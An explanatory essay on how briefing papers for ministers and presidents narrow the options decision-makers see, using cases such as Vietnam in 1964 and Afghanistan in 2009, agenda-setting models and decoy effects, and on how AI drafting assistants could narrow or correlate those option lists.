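# How AI-drafted briefings could narrow the options senior officials consider

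## How does a problem become a list of options on a senior official's desk?

Ministers and agency heads make many of their decisions from a briefing, a short paper written by someone else that explains an issue and usually sets out a few options with a recommendation. British officials call this a submission, and American officials call it a decision memo. Officials now also use AI assistants to prepare briefings. These assistants are built on large language models (LLMs), programs that write by predicting what comes next in a text. They can search for evidence, summarise it and draft the list of options.

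AI drafting could narrow the options that the decision-maker, or principal, considers. This matters because the principal is responsible for the choice but seldom sees what the drafter left out, whether the drafter was a person, an AI assistant or both. People shortened lists of options long before LLMs existed, often for good reasons, so a fair comparison is between AI-drafted briefings and those produced by the ordinary process.

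Suppose a privately owned, regulated water company is running out of cash, and a minister has to decide what to do. The draft briefing offers an emergency government loan, higher bills for customers, or tighter supervision by the regulator. The government has at least five other options. It could put the company into special administration (a form of insolvency in which a court-appointed administrator keeps the water running), take it into public ownership, break it up, press its lenders to write down part of the debt, or wait. Some of these may be bad ideas, but a well-informed group would probably still want to look at them before choosing.

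### From commission to decision

Work on a briefing starts with a commission. Sometimes the minister states an aim and officials "work up options", in the words of *Making decisions in government*, a guide for ministers from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Sometimes officials pass a problem up through the department, or an outside event forces a decision, as with the water company. The commission may be a single line in an email, but its wording matters even at this stage, because keeping the company in business is a different task from keeping customers supplied with water.

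A policy team then gathers facts and thinks of responses. The Victorian Public Sector Commission, which advises public servants in the Australian state of Victoria, tells officers to bring a set of options when they bring a problem to a manager. Those options inform what the minister eventually sees, so a fairly junior person can set the range of options on the list.

The first draft has to fit a tight format. In *Working with Ministers*, a handbook for British officials from the coalition government of 2010 to 2015, the template for a submission runs from the issue and the recommendation through timing and background to the argument, where the drafter compares the "top three or four options", including doing nothing. The handbook also tells drafters to sort their material into musts, shoulds and coulds, and always to leave the coulds out of a minister's brief. Martin Stanley, in *Submissions*,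 another drafting guide for British officials, asks for a summary of "all the reasonably possible options", but wants it in two or three pages. He also suggests drafting the press notice first, because policies that are hard to understand and defend are often flawed. This is sensible advice, but it counts against an option such as a debt write-down, which may be a good idea even if it takes three paragraphs to explain.

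Other units then read the draft, a step known as clearance. In *Submissions of authority*, Greenway (2017) draws on his experience as a British civil servant to describe a sign-off "gauntlet" that can include the press office, finance, economists, scientists and the department's top official. He had seen submissions float around a department for months in "comment wars" while the minister did not know any work was happening. He says the paper is meant to frame a decision for the minister and to force the department into a common position. Those purposes can conflict, because dropping an option that one unit hates is an easy way to get agreement.

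The rules can protect disagreement. Under the State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures*, one office drafts and other offices with a substantial interest concur or dissent. If the offices cannot settle a dissent, the drafting office must send both the dissent and the proposal to someone senior to both sides. But the drafting office chooses most of the draft's readers, and it may go ahead without the view of an office that is causing delay. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *How to brief your minister* asks drafters to get input from across their organisation and other parts of government, and sometimes from outside experts.

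The paper now reaches the private office, the small team of civil servants around a British minister. According to the Institute for Government's *Ministers' private offices*, this team controls the flow of papers into the red box, which holds the minister's paperwork. It also checks the quality of advice, summarises papers and decides which ones the minister sees first, and many private secretaries add their own thoughts. Deciding what reaches the principal is generally called gatekeeping. In an interview cited in *Ministers reflect on the civil service* (McAlary and Bryer, 2026), former science minister George Freeman said he felt his private office saw itself as "gatekeeper to the ministerial sign-off".

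In the White House a staff secretary does similar work. *The Office of the Staff Secretary* (Tenpas and Hult, 2024) draws on interviews with people who had held the post. Jerry Jones, who held it under Presidents Nixon and Ford, recalled papers with "four or five choices and perhaps subchoices", and said the staff secretary had "almost total authority" over who commented on them. Another former staff secretary described reducing a six- or seven-page memo to one small sheet. Jones thought the job was "to kill ideas" by sending each proposal to the people most likely to oppose it and seeing whether it survived. This is a good defence of narrowing, since the options that survive criticism should be better as well as fewer. But the critics look for flaws in the proposals they are given. Looking for options that nobody proposed is a different task, and everyone in the chain can easily assume that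 someone else has done it.

In Britain, checking briefings for missing options falls partly to special advisers, the political appointees who work for a minister. The Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser* encourages them to flag omissions and expand the range of options, but they have little time to do so. One former adviser told the institute they received between 30 and 50 submissions a day. Another spoke of about 80 decisions a night, which would allow three minutes for each over four hours.

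*Working with Ministers* lists the contents of a typical box for a senior minister as 15 submissions, 20 briefings, 25 letters to sign and 110 press cuttings, among other things. The minister often reads it very late at night or very early in the morning. An experienced private secretary says there that the box can come back with one submission agreed, another lost behind the cooker and the rest unread.

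Ministers can always ask for more options than the briefing paper offers, and they can ignore its advice. Michael Fallon, a former defence secretary, recalled that he could tell officials he knew they recommended A, with B as second best, "but I'm doing C", and they would go off and do it. This example, however, is of a minister who already had an alternative in mind.

### Four sets of options

An option set is the group of courses of action in play at a given stage, and four of them are worth keeping apart. The feasible set holds everything the government could actually carry out. The generated set holds the options that somebody in the chain, or an assistant, has come up with. The presented set is what appears in the paper that reaches the principal, and the considered set is what the principal really weighs before choosing. In the simple case each set sits inside the next:

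considered ⊆ presented ⊆ generated ⊆ feasible

Real cases are messier. People come up with options that turn out to be illegal, and a minister can bring an option that no official listed.

*Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* defines option generation as forming "mental representations of candidates for goal-directed action". By this definition, a possible action becomes an option only once someone thinks of it as something they could do. Special administration, for example, is not an option for a team that never thinks of it, even if the law provides for it.

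Suppose all eight responses to the water company's trouble are feasible. The policy team thinks of six, missing the break-up and the debt write-down because nobody on the team knows much about corporate debt. The clearance process removes three more. The finance unit objects to the cost of public ownership, the press office thinks that waiting would look weak, and the lawyers want another week on special administration but the deadline comes first. The paper lists the remaining three options, but the private secretary's cover note mentions only the loan, which officials recommend, and higher bills. Late at night, the minister reads only the cover note and so sees two of the eight options.

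The minister cannot tell which of those losses are defensible and which are accidents. The paper would look the same if the team had never heard of special administration. This also makes it harder to work out what an AI assistant has changed, because the finished list doesn't show at what stage an option disappeared.

### How a list narrows

Plain omission is the most obvious way to lose an option: a workable course of action is simply absent from the page.

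The definition of the problem can rule options out before anyone compares them. This is part of framing, the choice of problem, words and criteria that makes some options look relevant and others not. The template in *Working with Ministers* suggests two forms for the issue line, "How to achieve X" and "Whether to do Y or Z". If the drafter writes "whether to lend to the company or let it raise bills", that excludes six of the eight options. "How to keep the company solvent" is broader, but it makes special administration, an insolvency procedure, hard to include. "How to keep the water running at an acceptable cost to the public" allows all eight. A reader may find this kind of narrowing harder to spot than an omission, because every option on the list fits the problem as stated.

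A drafter can also pad the list with weak options that are included only to be rejected. George Eustice, a former environment secretary, warned against submissions with three options where two "don't make any sense at all" and officials want the third. Tighter supervision may be one such option in the water example, since it does nothing for a company that cannot pay its staff next month. But sometimes the weak options are the only alternatives. Greenway imagines officials telling a minister that there are only three ways to change a regulation, one of them illegal and another "imbecilic", and he thinks a short paper is perfect for such a decision.

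Ranking leaves the list of options intact but changes how much of it the principal weighs. British drafting advice favours a single clear recommendation. Stanley would have officials phrase it so that the minister can just say yes or no, and he notes that a minister who finds the advice sensible and the issue uncontentious can ignore the reasons. This helps a minister who has only three minutes, but it also turns a choice among three options into a decision about whether to accept one. Greenway complains that delay makes this worse, because the paper arrives so late that the minister must either hold everything up or be "bounced into the pre-cooked recommendation".

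Counting the options in a briefing is therefore a poor measure of choice. A list of three may contain three live possibilities, or one.

### Where an assistant comes in

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) divides the training that gives an LLM its general abilities into three broad stages. The model first learns to predict next or missing words across a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. Developers then train it on smaller datasets to improve particular skills, such as following instructions. Finally, they adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements, often by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Training affects option lists because the model is more likely to produce what is common in its training text, and what is absent from that text is largely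 absent from its output.

The model writes one token (a common word fragment or symbol) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, software uses those probabilities to pick one, and the process repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different answers. Suppose special administration appears in one draft out of twenty, to use an invented figure. An official who asks once will probably not see it, and even asking ten separate times gives only about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

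The official's request, called the prompt, is only part of the text the model works from. A prompt such as "give me three ways to keep this company solvent" sets both the problem and the number of options. Whoever runs the assistant can also write a system prompt, a standing instruction that is added to every request and that the official may never see. Many assistants also use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the model's input. Redbox, an early British government tool, let officials upload their own documents for this purpose. If the collection holds ten years of price reviews and nothing on insolvency, the draft will probably focus on prices.

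Officials can use an AI assistant at almost any stage of this process. In early 2025 the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* described officials using LLMs to synthesise evidence and suggest a policy, and envisaged them correcting an LLM's first draft or picking from its long list of options. These uses affect which options are generated, and any option missing at that stage stays missing unless a later reader thinks of it. The institute warned that LLMs tended to give "standard" answers unless the user pushed them further. A first draft might also implicitly put some political principles above others, it warned, and an official who did not question the draft could give advice at odds with the minister's views.

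AI assistants pose different risks later in the chain. A unit could use one to write its clearance comments, and if the same model wrote the draft, the review may not be very independent. A private office could use one to shorten a submission. Summaries already worried David Davis, a former Brexit secretary, who complained in the Institute for Government's guide about a long document with a two-page summary on top, then a one-page summary, then a private secretary's handwritten note. An assistant makes it almost effortless to add another layer of summary, and an option could be left out each time.

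Principals can also question an AI assistant directly, without going through the private office. The Institute for Government thought this might help ministers challenge their officials, or leave them attached to superficial talking points. In the water case, the minister could type "what else could we do?" and find special administration in the first line of the answer.

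## Who controlled the list of options before AI?

Political scientists have long argued that a leader's list of options reflects the offices that write it. On this view, known as bureaucratic politics, each unit recommends what suits its interests and what it already knows how to do. The best-known version comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. His *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) uses the 1962 crisis to compare three explanations of what governments do. In Model I, the usual explanation, a government behaves like one rational person who compares the alternatives and picks the best. In Model II, it is a loose collection of organisations that follow routines. In Model III, its decisions result from bargaining between officials who want different things.

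Model II is the most relevant to option lists. Allison argued that a leader's effective options are the routines that organisations can already carry out. China could enter the Korean War in 1950 only because it already had trained, equipped soldiers it could move there. Organisations also grow parochial, because they recruit similar people, keep them for years, reward certain behaviour and see only part of the available information. During the missile crisis, some of President Kennedy's advisers liked the idea of a "surgical" air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They depended for an estimate on the Air Force, which would have to fly the strike. The Air Force could not guarantee to destroy all the missiles, and the small strike grew into a plan for at least 500 sorties.

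In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Allison added that organisations want to control choices and not just present them, and that one way to do so is to offer "one real alternative framed by two extremes". *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) quotes that line in a critique of Allison's whole theory. Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and the White House, argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that each organisation defends what its dominant group regards as its essential mission, so an air force run by pilots will defend manned aircraft. Halperin's theory predicts that the finance unit in the water company example will object to public ownership almost regardless of its merits.

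E. E. Schattschneider had already made a broader claim. In his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, published as *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), he called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". He was talking about parties and elections. He argued that political opponents rarely agree on what the issue is, because whoever defines the issue chooses which conflict to have and so who is likely to win. He offered this as a way of looking at politics and told his audience that it could not be proved.

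In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz examined matters that never become issues because powerful people, or the values and procedures that favour them, keep those matters off the agenda. In an earlier article, they imagined a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at a faculty meeting but says nothing when the moment comes. The minutes would record no disagreement. This makes the theory hard to test, since an option that nobody dares to raise leaves very little written evidence. The American decision to put military pressure on North Vietnam is an exception, because many of the drafts and meeting records have become public.

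### Vietnam, November 1964

By the autumn of 1964 the American-backed government of South Vietnam was losing to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents supported by North Vietnam. On 1 November the Viet Cong shelled an American air base at Bien Hoa. President Lyndon Johnson responded by asking a working group from several agencies to re-examine the whole Vietnam policy and bring him alternatives. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, chaired the group, which first met on 3 November, the day Johnson won re-election.

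George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, and Bundy himself had each already written a longer list. Bundy said his paper contained "all the apparent heresies" he could think of. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records gives both lists, and comparing them with the later ones shows how the options changed in eight weeks.

| Date (1964) | Who wrote the list | Options |
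|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Ball | Continue as now; take over the war; bomb the North; work for a political settlement |
| 19 October | William Bundy | Continue as now; put sustained military pressure on the North; continue but tolerate talks among the Vietnamese; continue but propose talks; add a threat of force, then negotiate |
| 21 November | Working group | A: continue, with reprisals for major attacks; B: hit the North hard and fast; C: hit it more slowly, to bring about talks |
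| 1 December | Johnson's senior advisers | A slight increase in pressure now, then gradually heavier bombing of the North |

The fullest account of November is the Pentagon Papers' *Military Pressures Against NVN*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war (NVN is North Vietnam). It shows options A, B and C growing more alike over the month. The group added low-level attacks on the North to A, effectively dropped the negotiating part of B, and toughened C until it resembled the original B. One participant, Robert Johnson, complained that the stiffer C was hardly different from B. By the end, all three options included attacks on the North and set terms for talks that the Pentagon historians considered entirely unrealistic.

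Much of the narrowing happened in an argument about objectives, before anyone compared options. The first draft of the group's paper set out a fallback position in case the United States could not hold South Vietnam without unacceptable sacrifices. Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who represented the heads of the armed services (the Joint Chiefs of Staff), replied that there was no alternative to holding it. The final paper kept the fallback but dropped any suggestion that it might have advantages. Mustin also challenged the intelligence analysts, who saw very little chance that bombing would break North Vietnam's will, and the group's final estimate put more emphasis on what air strikes could achieve. This fits Allison's account well, because the military member defended a military solution and his colleagues softened their paper to accommodate him.

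The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* (1964) shows an option disappearing during Johnson's meeting with his advisers on 19 November. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said the planners had three broad alternatives, the first being "a negotiated settlement on any basis obtainable". When the president asked to hear the three again, William Bundy listed them, and the first had become the present policy plus reprisals. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother, then mentioned that work had not advanced on a "devil's advocate" paper making the case for negotiation and withdrawal. Others replied that Ball had made some progress but had been busy with other assignments.

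Ball had written a long paper on the subject six weeks earlier. He described it in Ball (1971), *Interview I*, recorded for Johnson's presidential library. He had dictated about 75 pages at home, through the night and without staff, challenging every assumption of the policy and setting out a plan for disengaging. He sent copies to Rusk, McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who all spoke at the meeting on 19 November. McNamara, Ball recalled, treated the memorandum "like a poisonous snake". The three men discussed it with Ball on two Saturday afternoons, but nobody gave it to the president, and Ball did not push for them to do so during an election campaign. Johnson received it only in January 1965, after Ball showed it to Bill Moyers, a White House aide, over lunch.

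Johnson therefore decided on 1 December without the paper. He approved the first phase, and the second in principle. The Pentagon historians concluded that his advisers had reached a consensus by compromise, "precluding any real Presidential choice among viable options". By their account, the group had rejected withdrawal almost before anyone raised it and had left two middle courses undeveloped. One was to cap the number of Americans in South Vietnam and build up a stronger position elsewhere, perhaps in Thailand. The other was to bomb briefly and conspicuously, then negotiate a neutral South Vietnam when the bombing failed. Because of its risks and costs, the group also put aside the massive intervention that the Joint Chiefs had at first wanted.

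It is less clear who was responsible. A presidential directive already committed the United States to an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, so withdrawal looked like a failure to answer the question. The Pentagon historians could not tell how far the group was guessing at Johnson's views, but thought the White House was probably giving some guidance. William Bundy, who drafted the options with a Defense Department colleague, may have had more doubts than his drafts suggest. The National Security Archive's *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later* cites a biography that describes a secret, dovish memorandum he wrote that same month. The origin of Ball's paper is also disputed. Bundy later wrote that the president had asked for it on 3 October, but neither Johnson's diary nor Rusk's appointment book records a meeting that day.

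After January, Ball sent Johnson a memorandum every few weeks. The president read them closely enough to challenge him on particular pages from memory. Two or three times Johnson agreed with him in a meeting, but a couple of weeks later the government took the step he had opposed. Johnson called Ball "my devil's advocate". Ball was prepared to accept the label, but he said that his dissent was deeply felt, and he thought the White House had spread the word that he argued the other side only as a matter of routine. In *Interview II* (Ball, 1971), he explained that he had accepted steps already taken because his colleagues would otherwise have stopped listening. He showed everything to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy first, and at least one paper went no further, a proposal for a six-power peace conference on which Rusk wrote "Not sent".

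So a missing option can help explain the decision of December 1964, but it cannot explain the whole war. From early 1965 the president knew the case for getting out and rejected it. Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon study, came to a similar view. *The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979) argued that policymakers knew the drawbacks of both action and inaction. Ball also had a personal stake in his account, which he gave seven years later, when events had largely proved him right. But the meeting record and the successive drafts, which do not depend on his memory, show the same loss of options.

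### Nixon, Obama and Whitehall

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, knew the trick of offering one real alternative between two extremes. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), he joked about officials who offer a choice of "nuclear war, present policy, or surrender". From January 1969 he ran a system meant to provide better choices, in which the White House commissioned studies from the departments and asked for distinct alternatives instead of an agreed recommendation. But the papers went first to a review group that Kissinger chaired, and he could add his own covering memo for the president. Halperin, who had helped design the system, worked on Kissinger's staff.

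The chairman of such a group can remove an option as easily as any department can. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, drafted a paper on Vietnam options for Kissinger at the end of 1968. Ellsberg later recalled that his draft included a complete American withdrawal, but that this option was missing when the paper reached the National Security Council. This is one participant's recollection, and Ellsberg went on to oppose the war and leak the Pentagon Papers. Kissinger took control with the approval of Nixon, who distrusted the State Department and wanted to run foreign policy from the White House.

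In the autumn of 2009, Barack Obama was deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan, and his commander there wanted 40,000. According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), the president's defence chiefs brought him four options that November. Two were not feasible and the other two were variations on the 40,000. "You have given me one option," Obama told them. Woodward also reports that Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, tried to withhold a smaller plan, for about 20,000 troops, that Vice President Joe Biden favoured, but Mullen's deputy, General James Cartwright, supplied it anyway.

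Woodward reconstructed these scenes largely from interviews with people who had a stake in the story. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, wrote in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that he did not believe the military had set out to trap the president. Both men could be right, because officers who sincerely think that 40,000 is the correct number will tend to produce variations on it. Obama eventually dictated his own terms, 30,000 troops with withdrawals to begin in July 2011, but few principals have the time or confidence to do that.

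British ministers have made the complaint about the system as a whole. The coalition government's *Civil Service Reform Plan* of June 2012 argued that Whitehall had a "virtual monopoly on policy development" and that policies therefore drew on too narrow a range of ideas. The government set up a small fund to buy policy advice from outside, and first used it to pay a think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research, to study how other countries run their civil services. This is much weaker evidence than the Vietnam drafts, because the charge is general and doesn't identify a particular option that officials removed. Ministers who dislike the advice they get also have a reason to call it narrow. Buying outside advice doesn't guarantee a wider list of options either, since ministers decide which outsiders to ask.

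### How many options do people usually weigh?

Organisations outside government also tend to consider few options. Paul Nutt, a management researcher at Ohio State University, spent decades studying decisions at companies, public bodies and charities by interviewing the people who made them. In one of his samples, of 168 decisions, described in Chip and Dan Heath's book *Decisive* (2013), only 29 per cent of the groups considered more than one alternative. The rest decided whether to do a single thing. Those yes-or-no decisions failed 52 per cent of the time in the long run, compared with 32 per cent when people had weighed at least two alternatives.

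Nutt's *Surprising but True* (1999) covered 356 decisions in medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada. About half failed, which Nutt attributed partly to managers who imposed a solution and limited the search for others.

The gap in failure rates does not prove that a second option would have prevented the failures, because a well-run organisation with plenty of time may both search harder for options and carry out its decisions better. Nutt also relied on what people remembered, and they may have forgotten ideas they dropped in the first week. But his figures are a reason not to judge any drafter against a perfect list. If the usual briefing on the water company contained one serious option and two included for show, a draft with three serious options would be an improvement, even if it missed the other five.

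### Did leaders get the lists they wanted?

Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, thought the bureaucratic account made excuses for presidents by portraying them as trapped by a permanent government. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), he argued that the president chooses most of the important advisers and sets the rules, so those advisers will share the president's values more than a random group of candidates would. He added that a president who takes an interest in an issue can compel officials to produce alternatives, and that even when he doesn't, officials know that defying his wishes is risky. If Krasner is right, the working group of 1964 may have left out withdrawal because its members correctly understood what Johnson wanted.

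The cases above partly support this serious objection. Nixon chose Kissinger's system, and Johnson could have asked on 19 November what had happened to the negotiated settlement. But a president has to know something is missing before demanding it. Obama could complain because he had asked for three distinct options and could see he had not received them.

Bendor and Hammond reexamined Allison's three models twenty years later and found that their logic was not rigorous. They pointed out that officials can disagree even when they want the same thing. Kennedy's advisers in the missile crisis may all have had the same goal and differed only over what would work, in which case their arguments were closer to joint problem-solving than to bargaining. How a principal should respond to a missing option therefore depends on why a unit left it out. The principal should be suspicious of a unit that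 is protecting its budget, but if the unit honestly believes the option would fail, suspicion is not much help and the principal needs someone with different beliefs.

They also asked why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. One possible reason is that subordinates have outside allies, especially in Congress, who can make trouble for him. The other is that subordinates know more than he does about which problems exist, what could be done and what happens after he decides. They thought this knowledge was a real but limited advantage, because a president can build a wide network of contacts and study a subject closely. Halperin and other earlier writers had suggested remedies of this kind.

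Bendor and Hammond's last criticism is that Allison compared organisations with a perfectly rational decision-maker, and beside that ideal any organisation looks like an obstacle. Herbert Simon, whose work Allison drew on, started from a single person with limited time and knowledge, who could not think of every alternative alone. By that standard, organisations add options. Bendor and Hammond give the example of school vouchers, which seem radical to a school administrator but fairly obvious to an economist, so an education department that employs both has more options to choose from. Similarly, a specialist in company rescues would probably have suggested the debt write-down that the water company's policy team missed.

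The best-supported part of the bureaucratic account concerns information. In international crises, busy leaders delegate information gathering to advisers who run different bureaucracies. Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, found that an adviser's position affected what information the leader received and how certain it sounded, though the older claim that advisers' preferences follow from their positions fit crises poorly. Some advisers concentrate on an adversary's political character, which is hard to assess, and others on its military strength, which is easier to assess. A leader who hears mostly from the second group may receive confident assessments that cover only part of the problem.

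The account also fits some decisions better than others. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, which compared several models of how presidents and their subordinates deal with each other. It found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his closest aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it. Vietnam and Afghanistan had a president's attention for months, but a minister with no strong opinion on water regulation may spend a few minutes on a submission about it, one of fifteen in the box that night. The drafter's list of options is most likely to determine the decision under those conditions.

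## How much influence does writing the list confer?

Ministers usually pick an option from the list they are given, but they may do so because they agree with the advice, not because the list's author has power. A better test of that power is whether they would have chosen differently from a fuller list. Economists have a simple model of this comparison.

### One proposal or nothing

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. The official, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the agenda setter, wants the largest budget that will pass, and may believe the schools need it.

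Suppose a single minister replaces the voters. The minister thinks £60 million is the right amount of support for the water company, and minds overshooting that figure as much as undershooting it. The drafter wants £110 million. The submission contains one proposal, and if the minister rejects it, the company gets no money. That would be £60 million below the minister's ideal, so the minister will accept anything up to £120 million, which is £60 million above it. The minister therefore approves the drafter's proposal of £110 million.

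If the company were due £40 million anyway, perhaps under an existing guarantee, the minister would reject anything above £80 million. In general, a minister with an ideal of *m* and a lower fallback of *q* will accept at most 2*m* − *q*. A rival's proposal has the same effect as a better fallback. If the finance ministry adds an option of £50 million, the minister can get within £10 million of the ideal, so the drafter can get no more than about £70 million.

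| If the minister rejects the drafter's proposal | Most the minister will accept | What the drafter gets |
|---|---|---|
| The company gets nothing | £120m | £110m |
| The company gets £40m | £80m | £80m |
| The minister can choose a rival option of £50m | £70m | About £70m |

In the last case the minister never chooses the rival option. Someone reviewing old submissions might take it for padding, yet removing it would cost the public £40 million. (The drafter has to know about it in advance. If the finance ministry adds it after the drafter has settled on £110 million, the minister will choose £50 million.)

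What happens if a proposal is rejected matters just as much. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one, although under standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. They also worried that zero-base budgeting could let agencies ask for more, if the only alternative to an agency's proposal was no programme at all. That plan, then before the US Congress, was meant to cut waste by making agencies justify their spending from zero every five years.

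In their model the setter cannot change the fallback, but a drafter can in effect change it, because they also write the paragraph on what happens if the official does nothing. If the company would really get £40 million but the submission implies that it would get nothing, the drafter gains £30 million without removing any options.

A group's decisions are harder to predict than a lone minister's. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that controlling the agenda is sometimes enough to control a committee's decision, but that nobody yet knew how wide the range of such circumstances was.

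### The right to decide and the knowledge to do it

A voter in one of these referendums cannot legally choose a figure that is not on the ballot, but a minister can usually choose anything lawful. If drafters still have power over ministers, it must come mostly from what ministers don't know.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The principal picks her own favourite if she is informed, but otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal, because at least one project would be a disaster and she can't tell which. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability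 (1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose a minister learns enough to decide on one submission in ten, and the drafter knows enough eight times in ten. The minister then decides 10 per cent of the cases and the drafter decides 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent. In the other 18 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. Overload and urgency both lower *E*, the minister's chance of knowing enough, which is why the evening box matters so much.

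When the minister checks more, a subordinate who expects to lose the argument has less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole find that, in a sense, the best-run organisations always have overloaded managers. They also show why a subordinate might leave things out: if the subordinate's aims differ enough from the principal's, a better-informed principal is a threat, so the subordinate does better by keeping quiet.

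The principal in their model is either completely informed, knowing what every candidate project would bring, or not informed at all. This overstates what ministers can learn from a briefing. A minister who reads the water submission three times learns a great deal about a loan, higher bills and tighter supervision, but nothing about special administration, which the submission omits. Careful reading protects the minister against a bad argument for a listed option much better than against an omission from the list.

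### What the other options on the page do

In both models an unattractive extra option is harmless, because the decision-maker ignores it. Experiments suggest that people don't always ignore it.

In the compromise effect, an option gains support because it sits in the middle. A minister without firm views, choosing between £60 million and £110 million, might pick the smaller sum. If the drafter adds £200 million, the £110 million starts to look moderate. Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* found that brands tended to gain market share when they became the compromise. The effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others, as ministers do.

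A decoy makes one option look better by being clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than another. Suppose a loan would take one week to arrange and cost £110 million, while special administration would take six weeks and cost £70 million. The drafter adds a loan through a new state fund, which would take three weeks and cost £130 million. Nobody should choose it, because it is slower and more expensive than the ordinary loan, but it is faster than special administration. Researchers call the resulting shift towards the ordinary loan the attraction effect, or asymmetric dominance.

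*Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) examined both effects in choices between policies. Most early experiments used hypothetical choices, so Herne (1999) tested the effects with gambles for real money, and they persisted. Decoys also influenced experts in public healthcare, according to *The management of bias and noise in public sector decision-making*. But Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, found a smaller attraction effect than earlier work had suggested, and large differences between people. None of these experiments tested ministers who had advisers and a week to think. The results make it plausible that a weak third option can tip a close decision, but they provide little evidence of how often that happens.

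### When control of the list gives little power

The drafter's advantage shrinks quickly if the minister already knows the missing option. A minister who has seen special administration used before can compare the loan with it rather than with nothing, so the drafter has to offer something at least as good.

Asking for more options helps too, but it takes time. Suppose the minister could send the submission back and get the ideal £60 million option next week, but considers a week's delay as bad as missing the ideal by £20 million. The minister will then accept anything up to £80 million today. The drafter can shift the decision only as far as the minister will tolerate to avoid the delay, so the drafter has more influence when the submission arrives the night before the deadline than when it arrives a month early.

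The minister also has to know what to ask for. In Romer and Rosenthal's model every option is an amount of money, and anyone offered £110 million can think of asking for £60 million. Special administration isn't an amount, and a minister who has never heard of it can't arrive at it by negotiating over the sum. The model may therefore overstate a drafter's power over amounts and understate it over kinds of action.

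Rivals help by supplying options the minister would not have thought of. Romer and Rosenthal attribute all of the agenda setter's advantage to "barriers to entry", meaning whatever stops other people from making proposals. A general got Biden's smaller troop plan for Afghanistan past such a barrier by supplying it against the wishes of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

Finally, the drafter gains nothing from controlling the list if the drafter and the minister want the same thing. A drafter who also thinks £60 million is right will propose £60 million whatever the fallback is.

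### A drafter with no department

An LLM has no budget to protect and no career in water regulation, so the simplest reason for the £110 million proposal, the drafter's self-interest, no longer applies. The LLM's drafts can still lean one way, and the official who writes the prompt still has interests.

Even an AI assistant whose goals fully match its user's should often give more than one answer. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model such an assistant for shopping, which has to infer what the customer wants from a vague request. A longer list is more likely to include something that suits the customer, but it takes longer to read. In one example, with 15 features that matter to the customer and plausible costs, the best list has 15 items. A minister's one-line commission is also a vague request, so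 it calls for a longer list than a precise commission would. But ministers often can't recognise a good insolvency procedure on sight, the way shoppers can recognise good headphones.

When the drafter has no stake in the outcome, the main danger is that everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose five people in different parts of government each draft options for the water company, and each has a 40 per cent chance of missing special administration. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. If all five rely on one LLM that tends to miss it, their errors coincide and that chance approaches 40 per cent.

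The 40 per cent figure applies if the LLM has blind spots, meaning that on four questions in ten it leaves out the key option every time. If it instead left out special administration at random in four drafts out of ten, five separate requests would be as good as five independent people, and the figure would be back at 1 per cent. Different prompts and different uploaded documents should bring the 40 per cent down somewhat.

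Even occasional sharing raises the risk well above 1 per cent. If the five drafters share a single draft on a fraction *s* of questions and work independently on the rest, the chance that all of them miss the option is

0.4*s* + 0.4⁵(1 − *s*)

This is about 5 per cent when they share a tenth of the time, 11 per cent when they share a quarter, and 21 per cent when they share half.

A better LLM doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If it misses the option only 20 per cent of the time, each office that adopts it halves its own error rate, but the chance that the whole government misses the option rises from 1 per cent to 20. The LLM would have to miss the option only 1 per cent of the time to match five independent people. But many submissions have only one drafter, and clearance mostly tests the options already there. The fair comparison for an ordinary submission may therefore be the LLM's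 20 per cent against a single drafter's 40, which clearly favours the LLM.

### Lessons from hiring

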